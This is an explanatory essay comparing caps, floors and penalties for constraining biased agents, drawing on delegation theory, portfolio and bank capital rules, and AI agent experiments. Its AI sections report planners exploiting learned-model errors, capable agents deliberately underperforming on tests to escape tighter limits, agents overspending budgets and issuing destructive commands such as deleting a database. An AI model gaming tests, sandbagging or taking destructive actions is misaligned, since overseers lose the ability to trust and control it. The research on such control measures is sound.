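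US sulphur dioxide permits illustrate both effects. From 2004, their price moved with expectations of tighter rules for 2010, which reflected new evidence on health. From 2006 it fell, eventually to zero, as the regulator reconsidered the rules and courts struck them down. A tax would have stayed the same until the government changed it. The permits therefore passed on an error that a tax would have blocked, which is the opposite of what happens with a mistaken agent.

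### Choosing which stakes to permit

A capped agent can stake less than the cap, but the comparison so far treats a cap as an order to stake an exact amount. In world trade, for example, governments agree on maximum tariffs and often charge less. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) cites an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9 percent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the agreed maximum. Unlike an exact order, a cap therefore uses some of the agent's information.

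Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) examines what a principal should do when an agent knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She cannot pay or fine the agent according to its choice and can only decide which actions to permit. An overconfident agent resembles a biased one when choosing its exposure, because it wants to stake more than the facts support.

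Scaling down the agent's recommendation is unreliable when the designer cannot check the agent's model. If the agent knows that the designer halves every request, it can ask for twice as much. Under a cap, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

The designer could leave a gap in the permitted stakes, for example by allowing anything up to 2 percent of wealth, and also exactly 6 percent, but nothing else. An agent that wanted 3.5 percent would then choose 2, while one that wanted 4.5 percent would choose 6. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a single interval is best when the designer's and the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

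Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which a cap is the best rule. In one set of conditions, the agent wants a larger action than the principal does, by an amount that does not depend directly on the agent's private information. Cases calling for high actions must also be at least as common as cases calling for low ones, and the agent's welfare must curve at most twice as sharply as the principal's. A cap is then best even if the principal could demand wasteful paperwork for larger actions. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) shows that when the agent's bias toward larger actions is small enough, the main condition left to check is the one on how common the cases are.

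### How high the cap should be

A small increase in a cap changes the stake only in cases where the agent wants to stake more than the cap. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the best stake, the best cap is the average of the best stakes in those cases.

Suppose an agent's recommended stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 percent of wealth, and the right stake is always half the recommendation. Recommendations above any level L then average L + 4, so the right stakes in those cases average (L + 4)/2. Setting this equal to L gives a cap of 4 percent. The agent recommends more than the cap 37 percent of the time, and in those cases its recommendations average 8 percent while the right stakes average 4 percent.

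The best cap is 1.3 percent if a quarter of each recommendation is real, and 12 percent if three quarters is. Small recommendations are more common than large ones here, so the simple conditions for a cap to be optimal do not hold. But the example meets Amador and Bagwell's more general conditions, provided recommendations have some maximum, so no other set of permitted stakes would do better than the cap.

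Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the theory to AI agents whose bias is unknown. The right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows what it is but wants an action b higher. The designer knows only the distribution of b. If no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best cap is

1 − √(mean bias² + variance of bias).

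If the bias is certain to be 0.3, the cap is 0.7. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the mean is the same but the cap falls to 0.64. The designer should therefore set a tighter cap when less certain about the agent. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the cap as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. They also prove that the designer gains nothing by offering agents a choice of different limits.

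Testing an agent beforehand can help if more capable agents are less biased, because the designer can then give higher scorers a looser cap. If more capable agents are more biased, she would like to give them a tighter cap, but a capable agent could avoid it by doing badly on the test on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues find that testing is useless in that case, and that the designer does best by giving every agent the same cap.

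A designer can also limit the kinds of decisions she delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with its goals and beliefs, while trusting it with a narrower set requires much less agreement.

For example, suppose an agent gives rain a 99 percent chance on half of all days and a 1 percent chance on the rest, when the true chances are 80 and 20 percent. Someone who knows only that it rains half the time should let the agent decide on any bet that pays $1 for rain and costs between 20 and 80 cents, because the agent will accept when the true chance is 80 percent and refuse when it is 20 percent. At 90 cents, the agent would accept bets that lose 10 cents on average. Limiting the price of the bets makes this overconfident agent useful without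 correcting its probabilities.

### When too little action does the harm

A designer who sets a cap assumes that less exposure is safer. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price could bring too few planes and end in disaster. His other main example is a factory that makes specialized ball bearings. If it makes too few, machines stand idle all along the production line, whereas surplus bearings only need to be stored. These are strong arguments for controlling quantities by setting a minimum, but a cap on flights or ball bearings would not help.

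In the theory of delegation, if the agent tends to do too little, the best rule under similar conditions is a floor instead of a cap. From 1934, the US Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts with other countries but limited their size, at first to 50 percent. As Bagwell and Amador explain, Congress favoured higher tariffs than the president did, so it set a floor under tariffs and left him free to make smaller cuts. Where policymakers may err in either direction, the best rule can require both a floor and a cap. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet find that a legislature should sometimes give the executive discretion over moderate shocks and set both limits for extreme ones.

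A cap can also block protective action if it applies to the wrong quantity. Suppose a trading agent may place orders for no more than $1 million a day and holds $20 million of shares in a company that turns out to be a fraud. It would need 20 days to sell them. A cap on the size of the holding would have limited the danger from the start and left the agent free to sell at once. Here selling reduces exposure, but sometimes buying does. A firm that has promised to deliver oil at a fixed price is at risk until it buys the oil, so a limit on purchases could leave it unprotected. The designer has to know which position is safe before she can decide whether to limit buying or selling.

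### Combining a cap with a penalty

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining pollution licences with charges. The licences guard against very high pollution if cleanup turns out to be expensive, and the charges give firms a reason to pollute less than their licences allow if cleanup is cheap. Weitzman (2018) points out that the best combination must do at least as well as either method alone, because a designer can always set the charge to zero or the limit so high that it never applies.

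A suitable penalty would exactly correct the agent whose recommendations are twice as large as they should be. If the agent minimizes the squared distance from its recommendation r, and the designer adds a charge equal to the square of the stake, the agent stakes r/2. Amador and Bagwell rule out this solution by assuming that any charge wastes resources for both sides, though they find that a sufficiently efficient payment can beat a cap. With AI agents, the charge may waste nothing because, as Bergemann and colleagues note, rewards in training are only numbers. They also stress that the preferences an AI system acquires in training may differ from its rewards, so the deployed agent may not respond to the charge as intended.

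The table compares the options when the penalty does work. It shows the average squared distance from the best stake, scaled so that an unrestricted agent scores 100 if it always recommends twice the best stake. The last column also includes worthless recommendations to stake 40 percent of wealth, which make up 1 percent of the total.

| Rule | Recommendations always twice too large | 1% of them worthless |
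|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 299 |
| Order to stake 2% | 50 | 50 |
| Cap of 4% | 26 | 28 |
| Penalty that halves every stake | 0 | 50 |
| Penalty with a cap of 7% | 3 | 9 |

With the penalty alone, the agent stakes 20 percent of wealth on each worthless bet. The 4 percent cap does better than the penalty when more than about one recommendation in 180 is worthless in this way. Combining the two does better than either alone when 1 percent are worthless, and loses little when none are. The cap in the combination is looser because the penalty already corrects the ordinary exaggeration, so the cap is needed only for the rare failures.

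With several agents, a designer can limit the total and let a price divide it among them. Weitzman shows that prices have an added advantage when many producers have unrelated costs, because production shifts to whoever can produce most cheaply. With σ = 1, C″ = 1 and B″ = −3, the advantage of a price rises from −1 with one producer to +0.35 with ten, but stays at −1 if all ten have identical costs. Dales's tradable permits keep the total fixed and still let production shift.

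A company could run ten trading agents in this way, fixing their total exposure and letting them bid for shares of it in an internal market. If the agents' estimates are sound, the exposure goes to the best opportunities. Otherwise, the highest bidder is likely to be the agent that most overestimates its edge, an example of the optimizer's curse. The fixed total limits what the company can lose, but the company also needs a cap on each agent to stop the most overconfident one from buying all the exposure.

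## Evidence from portfolios and bank regulation

Fund managers and bank regulators have long used both caps and tuned models, so their results show how each performs on real data. A fund can limit how much it holds of any one asset, or it can correct its estimates and then optimize without that limit. A regulator can limit a bank's total assets to a fixed multiple of its capital, or it can let the multiple depend on a model's estimate of how risky those assets are.

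### How a limit on one holding corrects an estimate

Harry Markowitz's standard method of choosing a portfolio, published in 1952, needs estimates of each asset's average return and variance. It also needs each asset's covariance with every other asset, a measure of how closely the two move together. For 500 shares, that means 124,750 covariances, which investors often estimate from only a few years of returns. The method puts the most money into the shares whose risk looks lowest, and investors have often underestimated the risk of those shares.

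Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, studied investors who look for the portfolio with the lowest variance. They proved that an upper limit on a holding works like an increase in that asset's estimated covariances. Let δᵢ be the rate at which half the portfolio's variance would fall if the investor could exceed the limit on asset i slightly. For any asset below its limit, δᵢ is zero. The investor then chooses the same portfolio as someone without limits who has added

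δᵢ + δⱼ

to the covariance between each pair of assets i and j, and 2δᵢ to the variance of asset i. (The full formula also subtracts a constant from every entry, which does not change the choice.)

Suppose an investor estimates that two uncorrelated assets have standard deviations of 10 and 20 percent, or variances of 0.01 and 0.04. Without a limit, she puts 80 percent of her money in the first asset. A limit of 60 percent makes δ equal to 0.01 for that asset, so she invests as if its variance were 0.03 and its covariance with the second asset were 0.01. If her estimate of the first asset's standard deviation then falls to 5 percent, she would hold 94 percent without the limit. With the limit she still holds 60 percent, as if the asset's variance were 0.0315. The correction grows as the estimated risk falls, whereas shrinkage by a fixed factor would let her holding increase.

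If both assets really have a standard deviation of 20 percent, the limit lowers the portfolio's standard deviation from 16.5 to 14.4 percent. But if the original estimates are right, the limit raises it from 8.9 to 10 percent.

Jagannathan and Ma focused on bans on short selling, where an investor sells borrowed shares and so has a negative holding. A ban sets a lower limit of zero on each holding. It works like lowering the investor's estimated covariances for the shares she would have sold short, which are often too high. The ban can reduce risk out of sample, meaning on returns she did not use for her estimates, even though it is a mistake in theory. Most shares move with the market, so the true lowest-variance portfolio would contain large negative holdings. With the ban in place, simple covariances from past returns did as well as estimates that used shrinkage, daily data or a model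 of the common factors behind returns.

The original proof was correct for short-selling bans but not for upper limits. In *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang supplied a missing term and confirmed the result for both.

### Equal weights against optimized portfolios

If a fund must invest all its money in N assets and can put at most 1/N in each, it has to hold equal amounts of them. Equal weighting is therefore the tightest possible limit on single holdings, and it needs no estimates. (It does not limit the total at risk, since the fund is still fully invested.)

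In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) calculated how much data an optimizing investor would need to beat equal weighting. For US shares, they estimated about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50. They also tested 14 optimizing models on seven sets of real returns. No model consistently beat equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation) or on their other measures. Curran and Zalla (2020) note in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* that the differences in performance were statistically insignificant, so the tests do not prove that equal weighting is better.

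A formula in Yuan and Zhou (2023), *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explains the 3,000 months. Let S be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and η the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. With many assets, a portfolio optimized on past returns achieves roughly this fraction of S:

√[(1 − η)/(1 + η/S²)].

Yuan and Zhou assume that the best possible Sharpe ratio, S, is 0.144 a month, or 0.5 a year, and that equal weighting achieves 85 percent of it. With 25 assets and ten years of data, the optimized portfolio achieves only 27 percent, and it needs about 3,200 months of data to match equal weighting. If equal weighting achieved only half of S, the optimized portfolio would need 433 months, or 36 years. The 3,000-month figure therefore depends on equal weights being nearly right. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal weights approach the best portfolio as the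 number of assets grows, if one common factor drives returns and the remaining risks average out.

Defenders of optimization replied that the tests had given it poor inputs. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that the problem was estimating average returns from short recent periods. Their optimized portfolios beat equal weights when they used longer samples, or even rough but plausible guesses. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the tested portfolios traded far too much, and proposed rules that traded less and did better even after trading costs. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing equal weights with an optimized portfolio beats equal weights alone only when there are few assets relative to the months of data.

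Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 tests with data up to 2023. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs, with estimates based on the previous ten years of data.

| Assets | Equal weights | Optimized | Optimized without short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
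| Country indexes | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Three US factor portfolios | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, and the market | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| The same, with three more factor portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The ban on short selling improved the optimized portfolio in the four datasets where free optimization did worse than equal weights. It lowered the Sharpe ratio in the two where free optimization did better, and removed most of the gain in one of those two. Many of the gaps between strategies are small enough to be due to chance.

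Sharpe ratios also understate the damage from extreme holdings. For the US industries, the optimized portfolio's returns varied so much that its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed monthly return an investor would value equally, was −142 percent. With the ban, it was +0.7 percent, close to the +0.8 percent for equal weights.

No strategy beat equal weights on every dataset and measure. More strategies beat it on some datasets than in 2009, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets. Longer estimation periods and less frequent trading did not change the overall result.

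### Two limits on a bank's assets

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, so a minimum of 3 percent limits a bank's assets to 33 times its capital, however safe the assets look. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by a total in which assets with higher estimated risk count for more. Under the first international agreement, the Basel Accord of 1988, a company loan counted in full and a mortgage at half its value. The second agreement, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate default risks.

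Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and its assets have an average risk weight of 20 percent. If it must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, it can hold $250 billion of assets. If its model halves the risk weights, it can hold $500 billion. A minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent limits it to about $133 billion in both cases.

The leverage ratio is a hard cap only if the accounts record the bank's exposure properly. A simple leverage ratio ignores commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. Accounting rules can also shrink measured assets, for example by letting US banks offset derivatives against each other, while many foreign banks report them in full.

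### Which ratio predicted bank failures

*The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of them failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. These banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1 percent level, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

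The ranking reversed among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio was significant at the 1 percent level, but the leverage ratio was not significant at the 10 percent level.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio reflected. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks because their risks are easier to measure. To look for evidence on the second explanation, they predicted small-bank failures from five standard indicators. With data on 100 banks, the five indicators together predicted failure less accurately than any one of them alone, and less accurately than giving every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks, they still did worse than a single measure of liquid assets. Complex models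 can therefore fail even for simple banks, but the test did not examine risk weights directly.

In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) extended the study to 116 large banks and found the same ranking. But they point out that the banks' risk-weighted ratios for 2006 still followed the 1988 rules, which had only a few risk categories. The result is therefore weaker evidence against banks' own models than it looks, because it compares a limit that ignores risk with one that measures it crudely.

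In their sample, 74 percent of the banks that failed had a leverage ratio below about 4.15 percent, but so did 35 percent of those that survived. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent. The American bank Wachovia had a ratio of 5.6 percent but still failed, partly because of its large holdings of subprime mortgages, a risk that a limit on total assets does not account for.

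Other studies also find that the better predictor of bank failure depends on the size of the bank and the length of the forecast. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. It found that the leverage ratio predicted the failures of large banks better than the risk-weighted ratio did, while both ratios mattered for smaller banks. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) studied US failures from 1989 to 1993 and found that the leverage ratio did about as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, but less well over longer periods.

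Estrella and colleagues also found that a leverage ratio below 2 percent identified 67 percent of the banks that failed within the next year, but only 20 percent of those that failed in the year after that. Many of the failing banks had probably lost most of their capital by the time the ratio fell that low. A good predictor of failure may therefore reflect losses that have already happened, while a limit has to take effect earlier to prevent them.

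Failure studies cannot show what would happen if a regulator enforced the ratio. Banks with little capital may also have been reckless in ways that a leverage limit would not have prevented. Once a limit applies, banks can meet it while taking more risk elsewhere, so the ratio may lose its predictive power, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues looked for this effect in data on 76 large banks. In North America, where regulators already enforced both ratios, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. In the rest of the world, where regulators enforced only the risk-weighted ratio, the leverage ratio did better. This pattern supports Haldane and Madouros's first explanation, though Buckmann and colleagues caution that banks in the two regions may also have faced different risks. The pattern does not mean that either limit was useless,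 because a limit that keeps every bank away from danger would also leave less difference between banks for the ratio to predict.

### Capital models in simulated histories

Aikman and colleagues also tested banks' own models in simulations. They took default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011, cut them into ten-year blocks and joined random blocks into 100 histories of 100,000 years each. In every year, a typical UK bank's portfolio of company loans had to have enough capital to cover its losses. One rule used the bank's own model to estimate default probabilities from the previous five years, and set capital so that losses should exceed it once in 1,000 years. Two simpler rules used fixed risk weights, one with the same weight for all loans and the other with weights set by outside credit ratings.

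Losses exceeded capital about ten times as often as intended under the model-based rule, and never under the simpler rules. The main problem was that the model used data from too short a period. After several quiet years, the bad years dropped out of the data, the estimated risk fell, and the bank needed little capital just before defaults rose again. The model did worse when losses had heavier tails but the same average and variance.

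The simpler rules had an advantage because the model-based rule required only about two thirds as much capital on average. But the fixed weights still did better when Aikman and colleagues scaled the rating-based weights to require the same average capital as the model.

The result reversed for the worst-rated loans. Losses exceeded capital in 6 percent of years under the model, compared with 30 percent under the equal weights and 19 percent under the rating-based weights. The model required two to three times as much capital for these loans. The fixed weights were too low, which shows that a limit chosen without regard to the model still has to suit the assets it covers.

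With about 20 years of data instead of five, the model met its target for the portfolio as a whole. Using a longer data period is a form of tuning, and it can do harm if the economy has changed. Aikman and colleagues also tested the five-year model with a rule that no estimated default rate could fall below half its historical average. With this minimum, losses exceeded capital only on the worst-rated loans, where the number of breaches fell by about a third. The bank also generally needed less capital than under the rating-based weights.

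### The Basel output floor

Bank regulators have adopted a similar combination. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, agreed on an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must calculate its capital from

max(modelled risk-weighted assets, 72.5% of standard risk-weighted assets),

where the standard figure uses the regulators' fixed weights. If the standard figure is $100 billion and the model gives $80 billion, the model decides. If the model gives $40 billion, the bank needs enough capital for $72.5 billion. A minimum on measured risk therefore works as a cap on assets relative to capital, but one that still allows more of some assets than others.

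Supporters of the floor argued that banks' models assigned very different risks to similar assets, and that competition rewarded the most optimistic models. Aikman and colleagues mention that some European banks' risk weights for mortgages had fallen to 5 percent. At that weight, an 8 percent minimum capital requirement means a bank needs only $0.40 of capital for a $100 mortgage. Sweden introduced a minimum weight of 25 percent, which raises the required capital to $2.

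European banks objected that the floor would penalize safe loans. The standard weights are high for many low-risk mortgages and for sound companies without credit ratings, and most European companies are unrated. The EU responded by phasing the floor in from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030, with lower standard weights for some of these loans until the end of 2032. These concessions reduce the cost to banks whose models are right, but delay protection against models that are wrong.

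### Riskier assets inside the limit

A leverage limit treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank that reaches the limit has a reason to give up the bond. Estrella and colleagues expected such banks to cut low-risk, easily sold assets such as US Treasury securities.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, $100 billion of loans and $300 billion of government bonds. A new minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent limits its assets to $333 billion. It can comply by selling $67 billion of bonds, which leaves its possible losses on loans unchanged. It can also swap bonds for loans to earn more from its remaining assets. If loans have a risk weight of 100 percent and bonds have a weight of zero, a risk-weighted capital minimum of 8 percent limits its loans to $125 billion. At that limit, loans make up 37.5 percent of its assets, up from 25 percent. Without the risk-weighted minimum,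 it could replace all its bonds with loans.

The shift seems to be much smaller in practice. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, by Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang, estimates that a leverage requirement raised risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points of total assets at the European banks it constrained. The paper concludes that the extra capital more than made up for the extra risk.

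If the bank in the example raised $2 billion of new capital instead of selling bonds, it would reach a leverage ratio of 3 percent. If its average risk weight then rose by 2 points, from 25 to 27 percent, its risk-weighted ratio would still improve from 10 to 11.1 percent. This is more direct evidence about a binding cap than failure prediction, because it measures how banks changed when a limit applied. But it relies on risk weights to measure the extra risk, so it would miss any risk that the weights do not reflect.

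The same concern led US regulators to relax their leverage rules for the largest banks in November 2025. These banks had needed a leverage ratio of 5 percent for the whole group and 6 percent for their main deposit-taking subsidiaries. The new rules lowered the group requirement to between about 3.5 and 4.25 percent, depending on the bank, and the subsidiary requirement to at most 4 percent. A subsidiary with a 4 percent requirement can hold up to 25 times its capital in assets, compared with about 17 times before.

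The regulators argued that the leverage ratio should be a backstop that seldom binds. When it binds all the time, it discourages banks from holding and trading Treasuries, and the market may need them to do so most in a crisis. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the change, replied that banks would more likely pay the freed capital to shareholders or seek higher returns than trade many more Treasuries. The change lowered the subsidiaries' required capital by more than $200 billion but lowered the groups' by less than 2 percent, because other rules still limited what the groups could pay out.

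Regulators could also have exempted Treasuries from the ratio, as the Federal Reserve did for a year from April 2020. An exemption removes the penalty on those assets without loosening the limit on loans. But Treasuries can lose value when interest rates rise, and with each exemption regulators must again judge which assets are safe.

### Several limits at once

Regulators can enforce both ratios instead of choosing between them. Buckmann and colleagues tested the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's long-term funding with its long-term funding needs. They treated a bank as likely to fail if it fell below the threshold for any of the three. The leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together at identifying up to about 80 percent of failures. When the aim was to identify a larger share, the combination produced fewer false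 alarms than any single ratio.

The combination also allowed looser thresholds. The table shows the thresholds that identified 85 percent of the failures with the fewest false alarms.

| Ratio | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding | 109% | 76% |

A leverage minimum of 4.15 percent lets a bank hold up to 24 times its capital in assets, compared with 20 times at 5 percent. The looser limit would restrict sound banks less, and the other two ratios would identify some of the weak banks it missed. However, using these figures to set the limits assumes that banks would not have changed their behaviour to meet them.

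## Evidence from learned world models and AI agents

Researchers can train the same AI agent repeatedly and change only the limit. This allows a more direct comparison of caps and penalties than banking does, because regulators cannot rerun a financial crisis with a different limit on banks.

### Planners that exploit a learned model

A learned world model is a program trained on recorded experience to predict the result of each possible action. A planner searches this model for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. If the model overrates some situations, the search tends to find them, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Researchers call this model exploitation. If the model independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step, a 100-step plan has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and the planner is more likely to choose plans whose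 errors raise the predicted reward.

These errors can affect an agent even after it stops using the model. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on imagined experience can retain the model's biases. If developers test the policy in the same world model, the test may repeat the model's errors instead of revealing them. A model can also predict rewards well but omit a fact that matters for safety, such as whether someone is standing in a robot's path.

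Two methods from 2020 try to keep agents out of situations where their models are unreliable. They are meant for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recordings. Both train several neural networks on the same recordings and use them to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, replaces the predicted reward with

predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty.

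MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated run with a large negative reward once its networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The agent has no reason to pursue rewards the model predicts beyond that point.

Suppose a delivery robot compares four routes, with λ set to 2 and MOReL's threshold set to 5.

| Route | Predicted reward | Estimated uncertainty | Value under MOPO | Value under MOReL |
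|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Rarely used ramp | 14 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Unfamiliar yard | 40 | 10 | 20 | Run stops |
| Closed glass door | 18 | 0.5 | 17 | 18 |

MOPO picks the yard because the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. MOReL rules out the yard but sends the robot into the glass door. Every doorway in the recordings was open, so all the networks confidently predict that the robot can get through. Raising the penalty weight λ to 4 does not help, because MOPO then picks the door too.

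MOReL's threshold stops the run abruptly, but it is not a hard cap because it depends on the agent's own networks, and networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. MOPO has the same weakness, yet Wang and colleagues use it as their example of a defence against errors in predicted dynamics. A speed limit in the robot's motor controller would not depend on the networks. It would not prevent the collision, but at 0.5 metres per second the robot would hit the glass with a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 2 metres per second.

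### Limits on average cost

In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. A common training method maximizes

reward − λ × cost,

raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average is below. The method searches for the charge that matches a limit on average cost, but it does not limit the cost of any single run.

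Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, point out that an agent held to an average budget across tasks can exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under generous ones. Suppose half its tasks have a budget of 10 steps and half have 40. An agent that always takes 20 steps stays below the average budget of 25 but exceeds every 10-step budget.

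The environment can instead keep a running balance, subtract the cost of each action, and refuse any action that costs more than the remaining balance. This caps the total cost of every run, as long as the environment counts the costs correctly. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which describes a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, argues that finite penalties cannot generally replace such limits. A large enough predicted gain would outweigh a finite penalty, as it would a low-impact penalty.

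### A hard limit on insulin interventions

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard limit with a penalty in a simulation of a teenager with type 1 diabetes. The agent could give fast-acting or long-acting insulin up to 40 times in 24 hours to keep blood glucose within a healthy range.

With the hard limit, the agent used all 40 interventions and kept glucose in range 91.0 percent of the time. With a small penalty for each intervention instead, it used 82.6 on average and kept glucose in range 96.7 percent of the time. Glucose did not fall too low in either case. The hard limit therefore held interventions to 40 but reduced time in range by nearly 6 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reason for the limit.

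The comparison used one training run for each method, one virtual patient, and one penalty size. A larger penalty might have brought the count below 40. The agent with the penalty also could not see how much of the budget remained, so the methods differed in more than the type of limit.

Results also depend on how well an agent uses a capped resource. Under the same cap, a simpler agent that chose both insulin doses at every step kept glucose in range only 61 percent of the time. On one test day, it gave no insulin for the first six hours while glucose rose to 255 milligrams per decilitre, above the healthy maximum of 180.

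Mguni and colleagues also tested two methods that learn from a cost signal, and both kept glucose in range only about 12 percent of the time. That result is weak evidence about penalties, because PPO, the standard algorithm underlying one of the methods, did about as badly without the penalty.

A second task, managing a warehouse's stock, allows a better comparison. The hard budget applied throughout. Adding a learned penalty to PPO reduced the share of customer demand it met from 98.6 to 61.5 percent. It intervened about 40 percent less often, so the penalty probably discouraged orders that the warehouse needed. However, results varied widely across the five training runs.

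### Teaching language agents to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues tested penalties on two open language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. The rest took place in a simple grid world. Budgets limited turns, app calls or tokens, and the agent could see its remaining budget at every turn. A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it within the budget.

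Telling the models about the budget did not reliably keep them within it. Before training, with 36 turns, the larger model succeeded within the budget on 37 percent of AppWorld tasks and the smaller one on 19 percent. The larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

The researchers then trained the models under different rules, seven of which are shown in the table. A rule's shortfall is the average gap, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget, between that rule and the best rule at each budget.

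| What happened when the agent overspent in training | Average shortfall | Share of budgets where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| The run stopped at the budget | 7.6 | 6.6% |
| The run continued but earned nothing | 3.3 | 12.4% |
| The run continued and earned −1 | 6.0 | 16.1% |
| A penalty grew along an S-shaped curve | 3.8 | 20.1% |
| A penalty grew in a straight line | 14.0 | 3.1% |
| The agent paid a learned price for overspending | 7.5 | 3.1% |
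| It paid a learned price plus a straight-line penalty | 2.9 | 10.8% |

Stopping every run at the budget worked less well than letting the agent overspend and giving it no reward. Lamb and colleagues explain that an overspent run helps the agent learn which actions to avoid, including those it takes after the budget runs out. A reward of −1 for overspending generally produced the best compliance but may have made agents too hesitant near the limit. Each rule apparently had only one training run per setting, so the small differences among the best rules may be due to chance.

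No rule made the agents comply every time, so a developer who needs a guarantee should enforce the budget while the agent is in use, even if the agent learned from penalties in a setting where overspending did no harm.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) make a stronger case for penalties. They trained a small language model to carry out tasks by typing computer commands, and penalized destructive ones such as deleting a database. The penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per task without a clear change in the success rate, which was only about 10 percent. On simpler tasks, nearly all runs had no violations. But when they removed the reward for completing the task, the agent learned to do nothing, because that was the easiest way to avoid penalties.

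An average of 0.66 destructive actions per task is still too many if one of them can delete a company's records. The penalty relied on an automatic check that recognized harmful commands. If such a check can run before a command executes, it can also block the command. The penalty would still help because the agent would waste less time on blocked commands.

### Language models that gamble

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each and access to a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so a player lost 10 percent of each stake on average and the best choice was not to play. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Gemma 2 9B from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Llama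 3.1 8B from Meta.

When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the rate rose to between 5 and 72 percent. Llama had the largest increase, from 0.4 to 72.3 percent.

Larger bets were only one cause of the bankruptcies. In another test, three of the models either had to bet a fixed amount each time or could bet anything up to that amount. On average, they went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the amount. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet only $15 to $20 on average but kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds. Eighteen bets of $17 total $306, three times the starting balance, with an average loss of about $31.

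Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could change its stake. With a maximum stake of $70, it went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it had to keep the stake it first chose, and in 85 percent when it could choose again each round. When it had to keep the same stake, it usually stopped after its first loss.

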